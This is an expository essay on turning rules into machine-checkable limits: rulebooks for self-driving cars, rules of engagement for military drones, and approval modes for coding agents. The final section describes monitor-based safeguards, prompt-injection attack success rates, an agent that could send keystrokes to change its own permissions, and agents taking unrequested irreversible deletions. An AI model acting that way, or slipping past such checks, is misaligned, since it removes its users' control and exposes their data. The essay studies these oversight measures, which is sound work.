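Before rulebooks, researchers studied the same problem under the name minimum-violation planning, in which a robot has to reach its goal while breaking the rules as little as possible. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, considered goals that a car can reach only by breaking some rule, such as "always travel in right lane". Their algorithm samples possible movements, joins them into a growing graph, and searches it for the path that breaks the rules least. They proved that the result approaches the best possible path as the graph grows, and implemented the method in simulation and on a self-driving car system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the general approach of penalizing each broken rule and minimizing the penalties.

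Earlier methods for ranking rules generally put all of them in a single order and measured every violation by how long it lasted. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, rulebooks instead let designers leave pairs of rules unranked and give each rule its own measure of violation. Separate measures matter because the duration of a collision is a poor measure of how bad it was.

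In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had rulebooks of about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. Comparing every pair of 200 rules would take 19,900 decisions, while comparing every pair of 12 groups would take 66.

Later work looked for ways to plan with such rankings. *Rule based optimal control* (Belta, 2023) sorts rules into groups of equal priority, ranks the groups, and relaxes the rules by priority when the car can't satisfy all of them. The same framework can also pass or fail a recorded trip. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* converts a ranking into a single reward that is always higher for a better-ranked path. Its planner produces 7 to 10 plans a second.

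Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if every rule is pass or fail. With three rules weighted 4, 2 and 1, breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking both of the others. But 200 rules would need a top weight of 2¹⁹⁹, and standard floating-point arithmetic would round away the penalties for the lowest rules. If scores can grow without limit, as delay can, no fixed weights can guarantee the ranking. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that planners that build several objectives into their cost functions often fail to reflect the intended order.

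### Finding every optimal plan

In February 2026, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. They show that a rulebook can express logical rules, constraints and optimization goals in one framework. They also prove that designers can always extend an incomplete ranking to a complete one without contradicting it, and that any plan optimal under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original.

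Their algorithm finds all the optimal plans, not just one. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the car's plan was among them. This check relies on the scores the car calculated at the time, so a car that failed to see a cyclist could still pass.

The algorithm needs each rule's violation score for a whole trip to equal the sum of the scores for its parts. It can then build plans piece by piece and drop the bad ones early. Seconds spent over the line can be summed like this, but the closest distance to the van can't, so a designer would have to score clearance differently, perhaps by the seconds spent too close.

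The number of optimal plans can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, tested the algorithm on a road map with 321,270 points and 794,830 connections. With four rules, it didn't finish any problem within five minutes on a laptop. Their own method, RA*pex, finished all but the three largest. It explores similar partial routes together and skips comparisons that the ranking has already settled.

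These tests involved searching a whole road network using made-up rules, which is much harder than comparing a few paths around a van. For a car in traffic, uncertainty about what will happen is the bigger difficulty.

### When a tiny gain outweighs everything

Under strict priority, any improvement on the top rule justifies any loss on the rules below it. This is attractive when the top rule is "don't hit anyone" and the car must choose between definitely hitting someone and definitely being delayed. In practice, almost every action carries some risk of collision, so the car compares one small risk with another.

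Suppose the car's software estimates the chance of a collision at 1 in a million for waiting, because someone might run into the back of the car, 2 in a million for crossing, and 50 in a million for squeezing. The car would wait however the designers ranked the lane line and progress, because waiting is safer by 1 in a million. If the estimate for waiting rose to 3 in a million, the car would cross, even if the line ranked far above progress. The lower rules would matter only when two options had exactly the same risk, which almost never happens with estimates of this kind.

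This objection rules out strict priority in its pure form. A car that followed strict priority would have to accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and it would never start most trips.

### Thresholds

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks* answers the objection by giving each rule a risk measure, such as CVaR or the average, and a threshold. The rule's new score is

max(risk − threshold, 0)

All risks at or below the threshold therefore count as equally acceptable, and the next rule decides between them. Here is what the car does about the van with different thresholds for collision:

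| Acceptable risk of collision | Options that meet it | If line ranks above progress | If progress ranks above line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in a million | None | Wait | Wait |
| 1.5 in a million | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10 in a million | Wait, cross | Wait | Cross |
| 100 in a million | All three | Wait | Cross |

At 100 in a million, squeezing meets the collision threshold, but the clearance rule still rules it out. In the top row, every option exceeds the threshold, so a chance constraint would leave the planner without a plan. With the rulebook, the planner chooses the option that exceeds the threshold by the least.

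The threshold is a risk setting. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* points out that planning under a chance constraint is a special case of a rulebook with two levels, safety above performance. Such planning shares the weakness of ignoring any risk below the limit. Above the threshold, strict priority applies in full.

A worked example shows how much depends on these numbers. A car doing 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, they are more likely to step out, because some will think it is giving way. The collision rule's score is the square of the speed at impact.

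| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Average score | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

The same ranking of rules can produce four different behaviours, depending on the settings the designers choose. If they accept a 0.1% chance of collision, the car keeps going. If they accept only a smaller chance, it moves over when the lane-keeping threshold is at least 1 metre and brakes hard otherwise. If they limit the worst possible score to 200 and don't let the car leave its lane, it slows gently, although its average score is then nearly eight times as high as if it kept going.

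*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies thresholds to a simulated motorway merge. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, avoid making the car behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap in front and behind, and drive comfortably. The algorithm starts with the top rule and keeps every path that meets its threshold, or the paths that come closest if none does. It then applies the next rule to the remaining paths. It can stop at any time and report how far its plan might be from the best one on each rule.

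The starting path was planned without accounting for the other cars, and it would have made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold allowed. The algorithm removed this excess in under a millisecond and reached its final path within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the roughly 370 risk evaluations the algorithm used, each based on simulations of how other drivers might react, so they don't show that a car could do all of this in real time.

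The gap rule in this test also shows how a threshold can change what a rule means. The rule requires a gap of three seconds, but its threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst cases, so a one-second gap can pass. Some allowance was necessary because the other two cars started only about 5.3 seconds apart, which left too little room for three seconds on both sides. Still, a regulator who approved the list of rules without the thresholds would not know what the car would do.

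### Ignoring small differences

Another remedy is to treat nearly equal scores as equal. In an example from Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, where smaller scores are better, one plan scores 1 on the top rule and 1,000,000 on the lower-priority rule, and another scores 1.001 and 1. Strict priority picks the first plan because it is better by 0.001 on the top rule. A planner that ignored differences of up to 10% would sensibly pick the second.

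However, such a tolerance can make preferences run in circles. Suppose the planner ignores differences of up to 60%, and collision ranks above delay:

| Option | Risk of collision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 300 seconds |
| B | 1.5 in a million | 100 seconds |
| C | 2 in a million | 30 seconds |

B beats A because their risks count as equal and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But C has twice the risk of A, so A beats C, and the planner has no best option.

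Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues reject this kind of tolerance because it breaks a property that lets their search discard plans safely. They use a looser definition that treats the two plans in their example as equivalent, so the search may return the one that scores 1,000,000. They acknowledge that the plans it returns may not be close to optimal. Their tolerance makes the search faster but doesn't resolve the objection to strict priority.

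Thresholds are the better remedy because they compare each option with a fixed number instead of with another option, so preferences can't form a cycle. With either remedy, someone still has to choose how much risk is too small to matter, but a rulebook gives each rule its own number, which a regulator can inspect.

### Rankings that depend on the situation

Many contextual rules don't require a new ranking. When there is no ambulance, every option scores zero on a rule such as "make way for ambulances", so the rule has no effect. When an ambulance comes up behind the car, waiting behind the van violates the rule. If that rule ranks above the lane-line rule, the car crosses the line. Similarly, if the law allows drivers to cross the line to pass an obstruction, crossing scores zero on the lane-line rule and beats waiting under any ranking. Engineers should build context into the rules like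 this where they can, because they then have only one ranking to check.

A separate ranking is necessary when the order of two rules has to change with the situation. On an ordinary trip, staying within the lane line might rank above making progress, but the order might reverse when the car is carrying someone who is bleeding. The software then has to recognize the situation, and it will sometimes get it wrong. If every ranking has the same top rules, in the same order and with the same thresholds, a mistake may delay the trip or break a minor rule, but it won't make the car squeeze past the van.

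Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. Manufacturers would decide the rest. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* cites evidence that people disagree about the best way to drive, so the debate may be difficult. Legislators may also want to set some of the lower priorities. If they agree with D'Amato and colleagues that a car shouldn't break explicit rules to save time, they can rank staying in the lane above making progress. Manufacturers then couldn't sell a car that crosses the lane line merely to save time.

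Censi and colleagues would also let cars learn some settings from local drivers, such as how much clearance to leave around obstacles. They say this can't compromise safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules still rank highest. That is true only if the car predicts collisions correctly. Clearance protects people when those predictions are wrong, so learned clearances need a fixed minimum.

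An operator's setting can work within the same structure. If the law doesn't rank staying within the lane line against making progress, a car could offer a "patient" mode that ranks the lane line higher and a "brisk" mode that ranks progress higher. Both modes refine the legal rulebook, so neither can reverse a preference the law has fixed. An engineer can confirm this by checking the rankings, without testing every situation.

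This protection doesn't extend to thresholds. Waiting strictly beats crossing when the collision threshold is 1.5 in a million, but crossing wins in brisk mode when the threshold is 10 in a million, even though the collision rule's rank is the same. A law that fixed only the order of the rules would therefore let a manufacturer or operator choose how much danger other people face. The law also has to fix the thresholds for harm to third parties.

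Operators could still adjust the thresholds that protect their own property. For the supply vehicle, the first priority would be avoiding harm to bystanders, with a fixed threshold. The second would be avoiding loss of the vehicle, with a threshold that the dispatcher can adjust within a permitted range, and the third would be travel time. If all three routes meet the limit for bystanders, the dispatcher's threshold selects the same routes as the chance constraint did, except when no route can meet it. At a threshold of 0.005%, for example, the vehicle takes route C, which comes closest to the limit, instead of reporting that it has no plan.

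## Turning rules of engagement into machine-readable limits

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military unit's orders on the use of force. A vehicle gets permission to use force from these rules, not from a dispatcher who lets it accept more danger. ROE can change within hours, so software that follows them must be able to change too.

### What the rules contain and who sets them

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, contains model rules that countries can adapt. They cover self-defence and attacks, as well as steps short of an attack, such as approaching a border, searching someone or firing a warning shot.

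National authorities approve the rules and pass them down the chain of command. A commander further down can ask for different rules and can usually tighten the existing ones, but can't loosen them without approval from above.

Rules of engagement (ROE) can't permit what the law of armed conflict forbids. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments often make ROE stricter than the law for political reasons, for example by banning strikes near a neutral country's border.

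A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. A drone could obey every rule and still defeat the intent, for instance by flying low over a village it was meant to watch unnoticed.

### Which parts a machine can check

Areas, time periods and approvals are the easiest parts of rules of engagement to encode. An area can be stored as a shape on a map, a period as a start and an end time, and an approval as a signed message from an authorised officer.

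Limits on classes of object are harder to make machine-readable. To apply a rule such as "rocket launchers only", the system relies on a camera and software that can give only a probability that a vehicle is a launcher. Suppose the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. If half the vehicles on a road are launchers and the rest are lorries, 99% of the vehicles it labels as launchers are launchers. If only one in 200 is a launcher, the figure falls to about a third, so the same rule and software are far less reliable on a busy civilian road. Someone also has to choose how high the probability must be before the system treats a vehicle as a launcher. This choice is a risk setting, and the risk falls on third parties.

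People are harder to classify than objects such as launchers because their legal status depends on what they do. For example, a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

Hostile intent, necessity and proportionality require judgement. US rules describe hostile intent as a threat of imminent force. Someone digging beside a road at dawn may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and a local patrol may know which. Necessity can depend on whether a warning would be enough. Proportionality compares harm to civilians with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the advantage of attacking it depends on the commander's plan.

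### An order that changes during a mission

Suppose a drone is watching a road near an outpost under the order "observe only". Its software needs the drone's location, the time, and the limits of its permitted airspace. The software lets the drone fly, film and report, and disables every other action.

Rockets then hit the outpost. Headquarters issues a new order that allows the drone to disable rocket launchers in area K until noon, as long as a named officer approves each attack.

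| Condition | What the machine needs to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The order is in force | Who issued it, whether they had the authority, and whether a later order replaces it | A lost radio link can hide a cancellation |
| It is before noon | The time | Almost none |
| The target is in area K | The target's position and the likely error | A target near the boundary may be outside it |
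| The target is a launcher | What the camera shows and how common launchers are there | Other vehicles look similar |
| The officer has approved | A signed approval for this particular target | The scene can change after the approval |
| Harm to civilians would not be excessive | Who is nearby and what the attack would achieve | People may be indoors, and no sensor measures military advantage |

Even the map condition involves some risk. If the launcher appears to be 40 metres inside the boundary and the position estimate has a standard deviation of 25 metres, there is about a 5% chance that the launcher is outside.

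The approval also needs limits. A bus travelling at 15 metres per second can cover 900 metres during a 60-second approval. The approval should lapse as soon as anyone new comes near the target, so the drone has to keep watching the area.

A drone's software should require strict proof of who sent an order allowing force, but accept an order to hold fire on weaker evidence. If the radio link drops, the drone should go back to observing. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the radio, which might leave an outpost that the drone protects exposed, but if the drone could keep using force without a link, nobody could call it off.

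The officer's approval can't be the only safeguard, since three people in the MIT experiment approved strikes that their orders forbade. The software should check the area, time and type of target first, and send the officer only requests that pass. The officer can then concentrate on necessity and proportionality. The operator's risk setting should not affect any of these conditions.

### The ethical governor

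The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech made the best-known early attempt to encode such limits, in work for the US Army that led to the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program that sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It allows the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule requires the system to act. It then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable.

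Arkin's team demonstrated the ethical governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor kept it from firing because the rules protected the site.

In this design, adding a prohibition can only rule out attacks, so a commander can tighten the rules without causing an unexpected new attack. But the governor relies on other software or a person to establish that the place is a cemetery and that the people are fighters. People also have to decide beforehand how much harm a target's importance could justify, and the program then applies that judgement about proportionality.

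### Orders that an officer can read and approve

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California start with the mission order instead of the weapon. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) describes a language for writing orders that both officers and robots can read. A mission is a set of goals, and each goal specifies which goal to attempt next if it succeeds and which if it fails. In one example, an underwater vehicle searches area A. If the search succeeds, the vehicle takes samples there before moving to area B. If the search fails, it goes straight to B. It then meets another craft in area C and returns for recovery.

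The order includes limits on the vehicle's behaviour. Software checks the whole order for contradictions, and an officer then decides whether to approve it. Brutzman's test for approval is whether the officer is confident that their own team could carry out the same mission. An officer who can't understand the order should send it back, because it is probably unclear.

The team wrote its rules for valid missions in description logic, a restricted form of logic that lets software check definitions for consistency. It can express a rule such as "a mission must start with exactly one goal", but Brutzman lists two important rules that it can't express. The first is that a vehicle may not perform a mission unless it can accomplish all of the goals, and the second is that it must be able to identify all of the constraints. The second matters most for the drone. If the drone can't recognise surrender,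 it shouldn't receive an order that depends on recognising it, and the team needs another kind of check to enforce this.

By September 2020, the team had converted missions into a form that software could check, and was still building and testing a set of examples, including the rescue of a sailor who had fallen overboard. This work shows that software can find contradictions in an order before a robot leaves. But a consistent order can still be unlawful, and the robot can still misinterpret its sensor data. Brutzman thinks machine learning can help with that interpretation but is unsuitable for following rules of engagement.

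### Language models that read the rules

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and give the rules to a language model. They simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. The rules included protecting restricted areas and verifying the identity of a vehicle's occupants before escalating.

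When a command arrives, a search program finds the three rules whose wording is most similar to it. A language model takes the command, those rules and the robots' current positions, then generates a plan. The same model, with different instructions, checks whether the plan follows the rules.

The team tested four small models on ten commands, on a desktop computer without a graphics card. Gemma-2B, the smallest, passed all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B passed eight according to the judge but only seven under a strict reading of the rules. The command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" conflicts with a rule to keep at least one robot at every gate, but some models obeyed it and left the other gates unguarded.

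Ten commands are too few to establish reliability, because a model that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about 5% of the time. The design also has weaknesses that a better model wouldn't fix. If the search misses the relevant rule, the model never receives it. The east-gate command, measured by shared words alone, is slightly closer to a rule such as "A drone must continuously monitor the east gate checkpoint" than to the rule it breaks. The judge may also repeat the planner's mistakes, since both are the same model.

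A few lines of ordinary code could count the robots left at each gate and reject the plan. Language models are more useful for turning an officer's words into a draft order, which can then be tested with fixed checks and reviewed by a person.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes encoding rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as clauses in a digital legal document, which a legal officer reviews. A cryptographic approval would put a mission plan into effect. For some types of attack, the weapon would stay locked until several designated officers had each given permission through separately run systems. This would leave a clear record of who allowed what. But the paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Several approvals also add little protection if all the officers rely on the same wrong information.

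### Measuring how hard a situation is

An encoded limit may work on an empty plain and fail in a market. The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called ASIMOV to measure this difference by scoring how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts and says the programme is not building weapons. The agency treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work.

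A team led by the software company Kitware (2024) won one contract, worth $3.9 million. In May 2026, researchers from most of the same organisations published *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which breaks five broad principles, such as "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can record. It then rates each simulated situation for difficulty on a scale up to 100.

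In their example of spotting vehicles from a drone, the difficulty rating depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. The overall rating is that of the easiest factor, so a drone flying at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours from midday, gets a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining. The team chose this method so that a success never earns more credit than it deserves, but it also makes a failure in terrible conditions look like a failure in easy ones. The difficulty of seeing through fog is also different from the difficulty of deciding what is right.

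Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, across 215 set-ups with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The drone was good at identifying objects and usually completed its mission, but it was poor at refraining from marking targets near civilians, even in set-ups rated as easy. They conclude that the drone shouldn't operate where civilians are likely to be present.

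The drone's conditions for acting included a confident detection, several views of the object and consistent labels. If none of the conditions concerned the distance to civilians, that would explain the failure, and a designer could add one that did. The test exposed a problem that the mission success rate would have hidden, but it doesn't show that a distance rule would be enough to make the drone's decisions proportionate.

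The Australian university UNSW holds another ASIMOV contract (UNSW, 2025). In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, three of its researchers, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), tried to combine ethical scores into one number, with US defence funding. They score an autonomous weapon on "force protection", which stands for military advantage, and on "proportionality". They use invented data and assume that someone has already found a good way to measure both. The first scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. A higher combined score means that the weapon is more suitable for use in that scenario.

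| How the method sets the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly each score's variation is spread across scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far the simulation differs from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| How each score's information compares with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

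The second method reverses the ranking. It gives proportionality a weight of 93% because the expert's estimate for it differed more from the simulation, not because the expert called it more important. Scenario 1 ranks first when the weight on force protection is above about 46%, and the first and third methods both give weights close to that threshold.

Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters. Adding the scores also has the usual weakness of a weighted sum, because a large enough military advantage could give a high total to an attack that fails the legal test. A rulebook would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide how much civilian harm is excessive.

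### The dispute over delegating judgement

Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can wait to be sure of a target because it has no life to protect. An encoded ban also works at the end of a long battle, when a tired soldier might forget it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law places obligations on people, who have to make the legal judgements and answer for them. On this view, a program can't judge proportionality or be held legally responsible. In 2021, the ICRC called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a binding treaty.

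Arkin's side can answer that human judgement often fails. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, nevertheless argues for keeping human judgement. Opponents of delegation can also reply, with good reason, that a program can block unlawful attacks when a person is aiming the weapon, so an army can benefit from encoded bans without letting a machine choose targets.

Supporters of autonomy respond that people are sometimes too slow or out of contact. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Speed also makes human approval a weaker safeguard. An officer who receives 100 requests an hour has 36 seconds for each, barely enough to look at the picture. Critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supporters see the lack of time as a reason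 to rely on encoded rules, while critics see it as a reason to slow down.

A third group would accept delegation within narrow limits of time and place. The commander judges the whole operation in advance, then lets the weapon act while that judgement remains valid. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a 10-minute operation is about 8%, but over 12 hours it is more than 99%. A judgement that no civilians are present may therefore be sound for the shorter operation but not for the longer one.

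The ICRC's position is closer to this than the slogans suggest. It recommends that the autonomous weapons it wouldn't ban target only military objects, operate for a limited time and over a limited area, and be used only where no civilians are present. It also wants a person to supervise them and be able to intervene. Both groups could therefore accept a ship's missile defence on the open sea.

There is still disagreement about whether narrow limits will stay narrow, because the commanders who set them gain from widening them. Supporters of broader autonomy also object that these limits exclude the towns and busy roads where much of the fighting takes place. But judging proportionality is hardest in those places, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments provide no evidence that software can do it. The case for delegation is good for military objects in places without civilians, and weak elsewhere.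 Even where there are no civilians, software limits aren't enough by themselves. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, combine design constraints with human control and oversight throughout a system's life.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive that the department revised in January 2023. It is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

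The 2023 text requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. This requirement is close to the third group's position, and engineers can encode much of it.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before military units receive them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this meant either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or some had received waivers.

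On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September, so a newer text may replace the 2023 provisions described here. In May, Senator Joni Ernst had said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", The Cipher Brief reports. The proposed budget of the group responsible for fielding uncrewed systems had grown from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

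Part of the debate is about what the directive should cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) discusses the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes. This matters for encoded limits because a drone that correctly checks its area and time limits can still hit the wrong building if other software put that building on the target list.

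### What the UN talks decided

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

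An expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. Under the consensus rule, a single country can block the result, but the major military powers would have accepted any rule that passed.

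### Whether a commander may widen the limits

The conference produced no new rule on widening a weapon's limits during an operation. Existing law still applies, so no commander can authorise an unlawful attack. Within the law, the authority that approved the ROE decides whether to loosen them.

In the United States, the weapon's approval adds another limit. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review for a modified weapon if its software, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. This rule covers how weapons are developed and fielded, and doesn't directly address a commander who changes an order mid-mission. The most natural reading is that a commander can adjust the limits within what the review covered, if the ROE allow it, but can't use a new order to get around the review.

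Suppose officials approved the drone for use against military vehicles in open country. Extending area K into the next valley would need only a change to the ROE. Sending the drone into a town, or against people on foot, would probably need a new review or a waiver. Because the word "substantially" is imprecise, people could disagree about cases in between, such as a valley with one farm.

An engineer can turn the approved conditions into a permitted range. The control panel would let the commander choose only areas and targets within that range. The drone would need a separate, authenticated update to operate outside it, which would give the reviewers a chance to object.

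A software update can also take a weapon outside its approval, even if its orders don't change. A new version of the camera software might identify launchers differently, so the old test results would no longer apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests registering the exact version of each system's model and tying the legal review to it. A drone could then stay locked in "observe only" mode unless its software matched the version that officials had reviewed.

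## Permission rules for software agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. Like the drone ordered only to observe, an agent can do more than it should, so someone has to set the limit. The makers of coding agents, which write and run software, let users set it with approval modes. These range from requiring approval for each action to letting the agent act without it.

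An approval mode controls both an agent's autonomy and the risk its user accepts. A user who turns off approvals gets work done faster but accepts a greater chance that the agent will delete something important or leak a password. A risk-conditioned language model takes α as an input, whereas an approval mode mostly leaves the model unchanged and changes the checks around it.

### Approval modes in two products

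Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes six modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but normally edit nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Manual | Read files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the working folder |
| Auto | Take most actions, unless a second model blocks them |
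| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode allows or the user has approved in advance; it refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

The user can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. If the second model is checking an action when the user switches to a mode that doesn't use such checks, Claude Code discards the verdict and applies the new mode's rules. Rules that forbid a particular action hold in every mode. An administrator can remove auto mode from the list of modes. In auto mode, the second model also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, because the agent could use them to change its own permissions.

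OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and an approval setting determines when the agent must stop and ask. The app combines them into three modes. In "Ask for approval", Codex can edit files in its workspace and run routine commands, but asks the user before going further. In "Auto-review", a second agent decides whether to approve those requests. In "Full access", Codex can edit any file and use the network without approval.

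OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") notes that changing the reviewer doesn't widen the sandbox. A user can therefore avoid most prompts without giving Codex full access to the computer. The configuration for OpenAI's own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows the read-only and workspace sandboxes but not full access.

### How people use the modes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some commands. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with "python", which in practice allows almost any program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the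 same kind of rule among its own staff. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

In the MIT dial experiment, many people never changed the setting. But coding agents interrupt their users far more often, which gives people a strong reason to loosen the controls. A strict default can therefore push users to the loosest mode.

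The 97% approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but the gap between them and auto mode is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

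Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work.

OpenAI's figures suggest that an automatic reviewer can remove most interruptions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. In tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible deletions that the user hadn't asked for. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing and never reviews what happens inside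 the sandbox.

Both companies also worry about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or email. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks against it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

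### Why fixed permissions fail

A fixed permission such as "may delete email" is too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others. An agent should delete messages when the user asks it to clear out junk, but doing so would be harmful when the user wants a summary of the inbox. It needs to send email to carry out "send Alice an update", but during "summarise my unread emails" the ability to send mainly gives an attacker a way to get data out.

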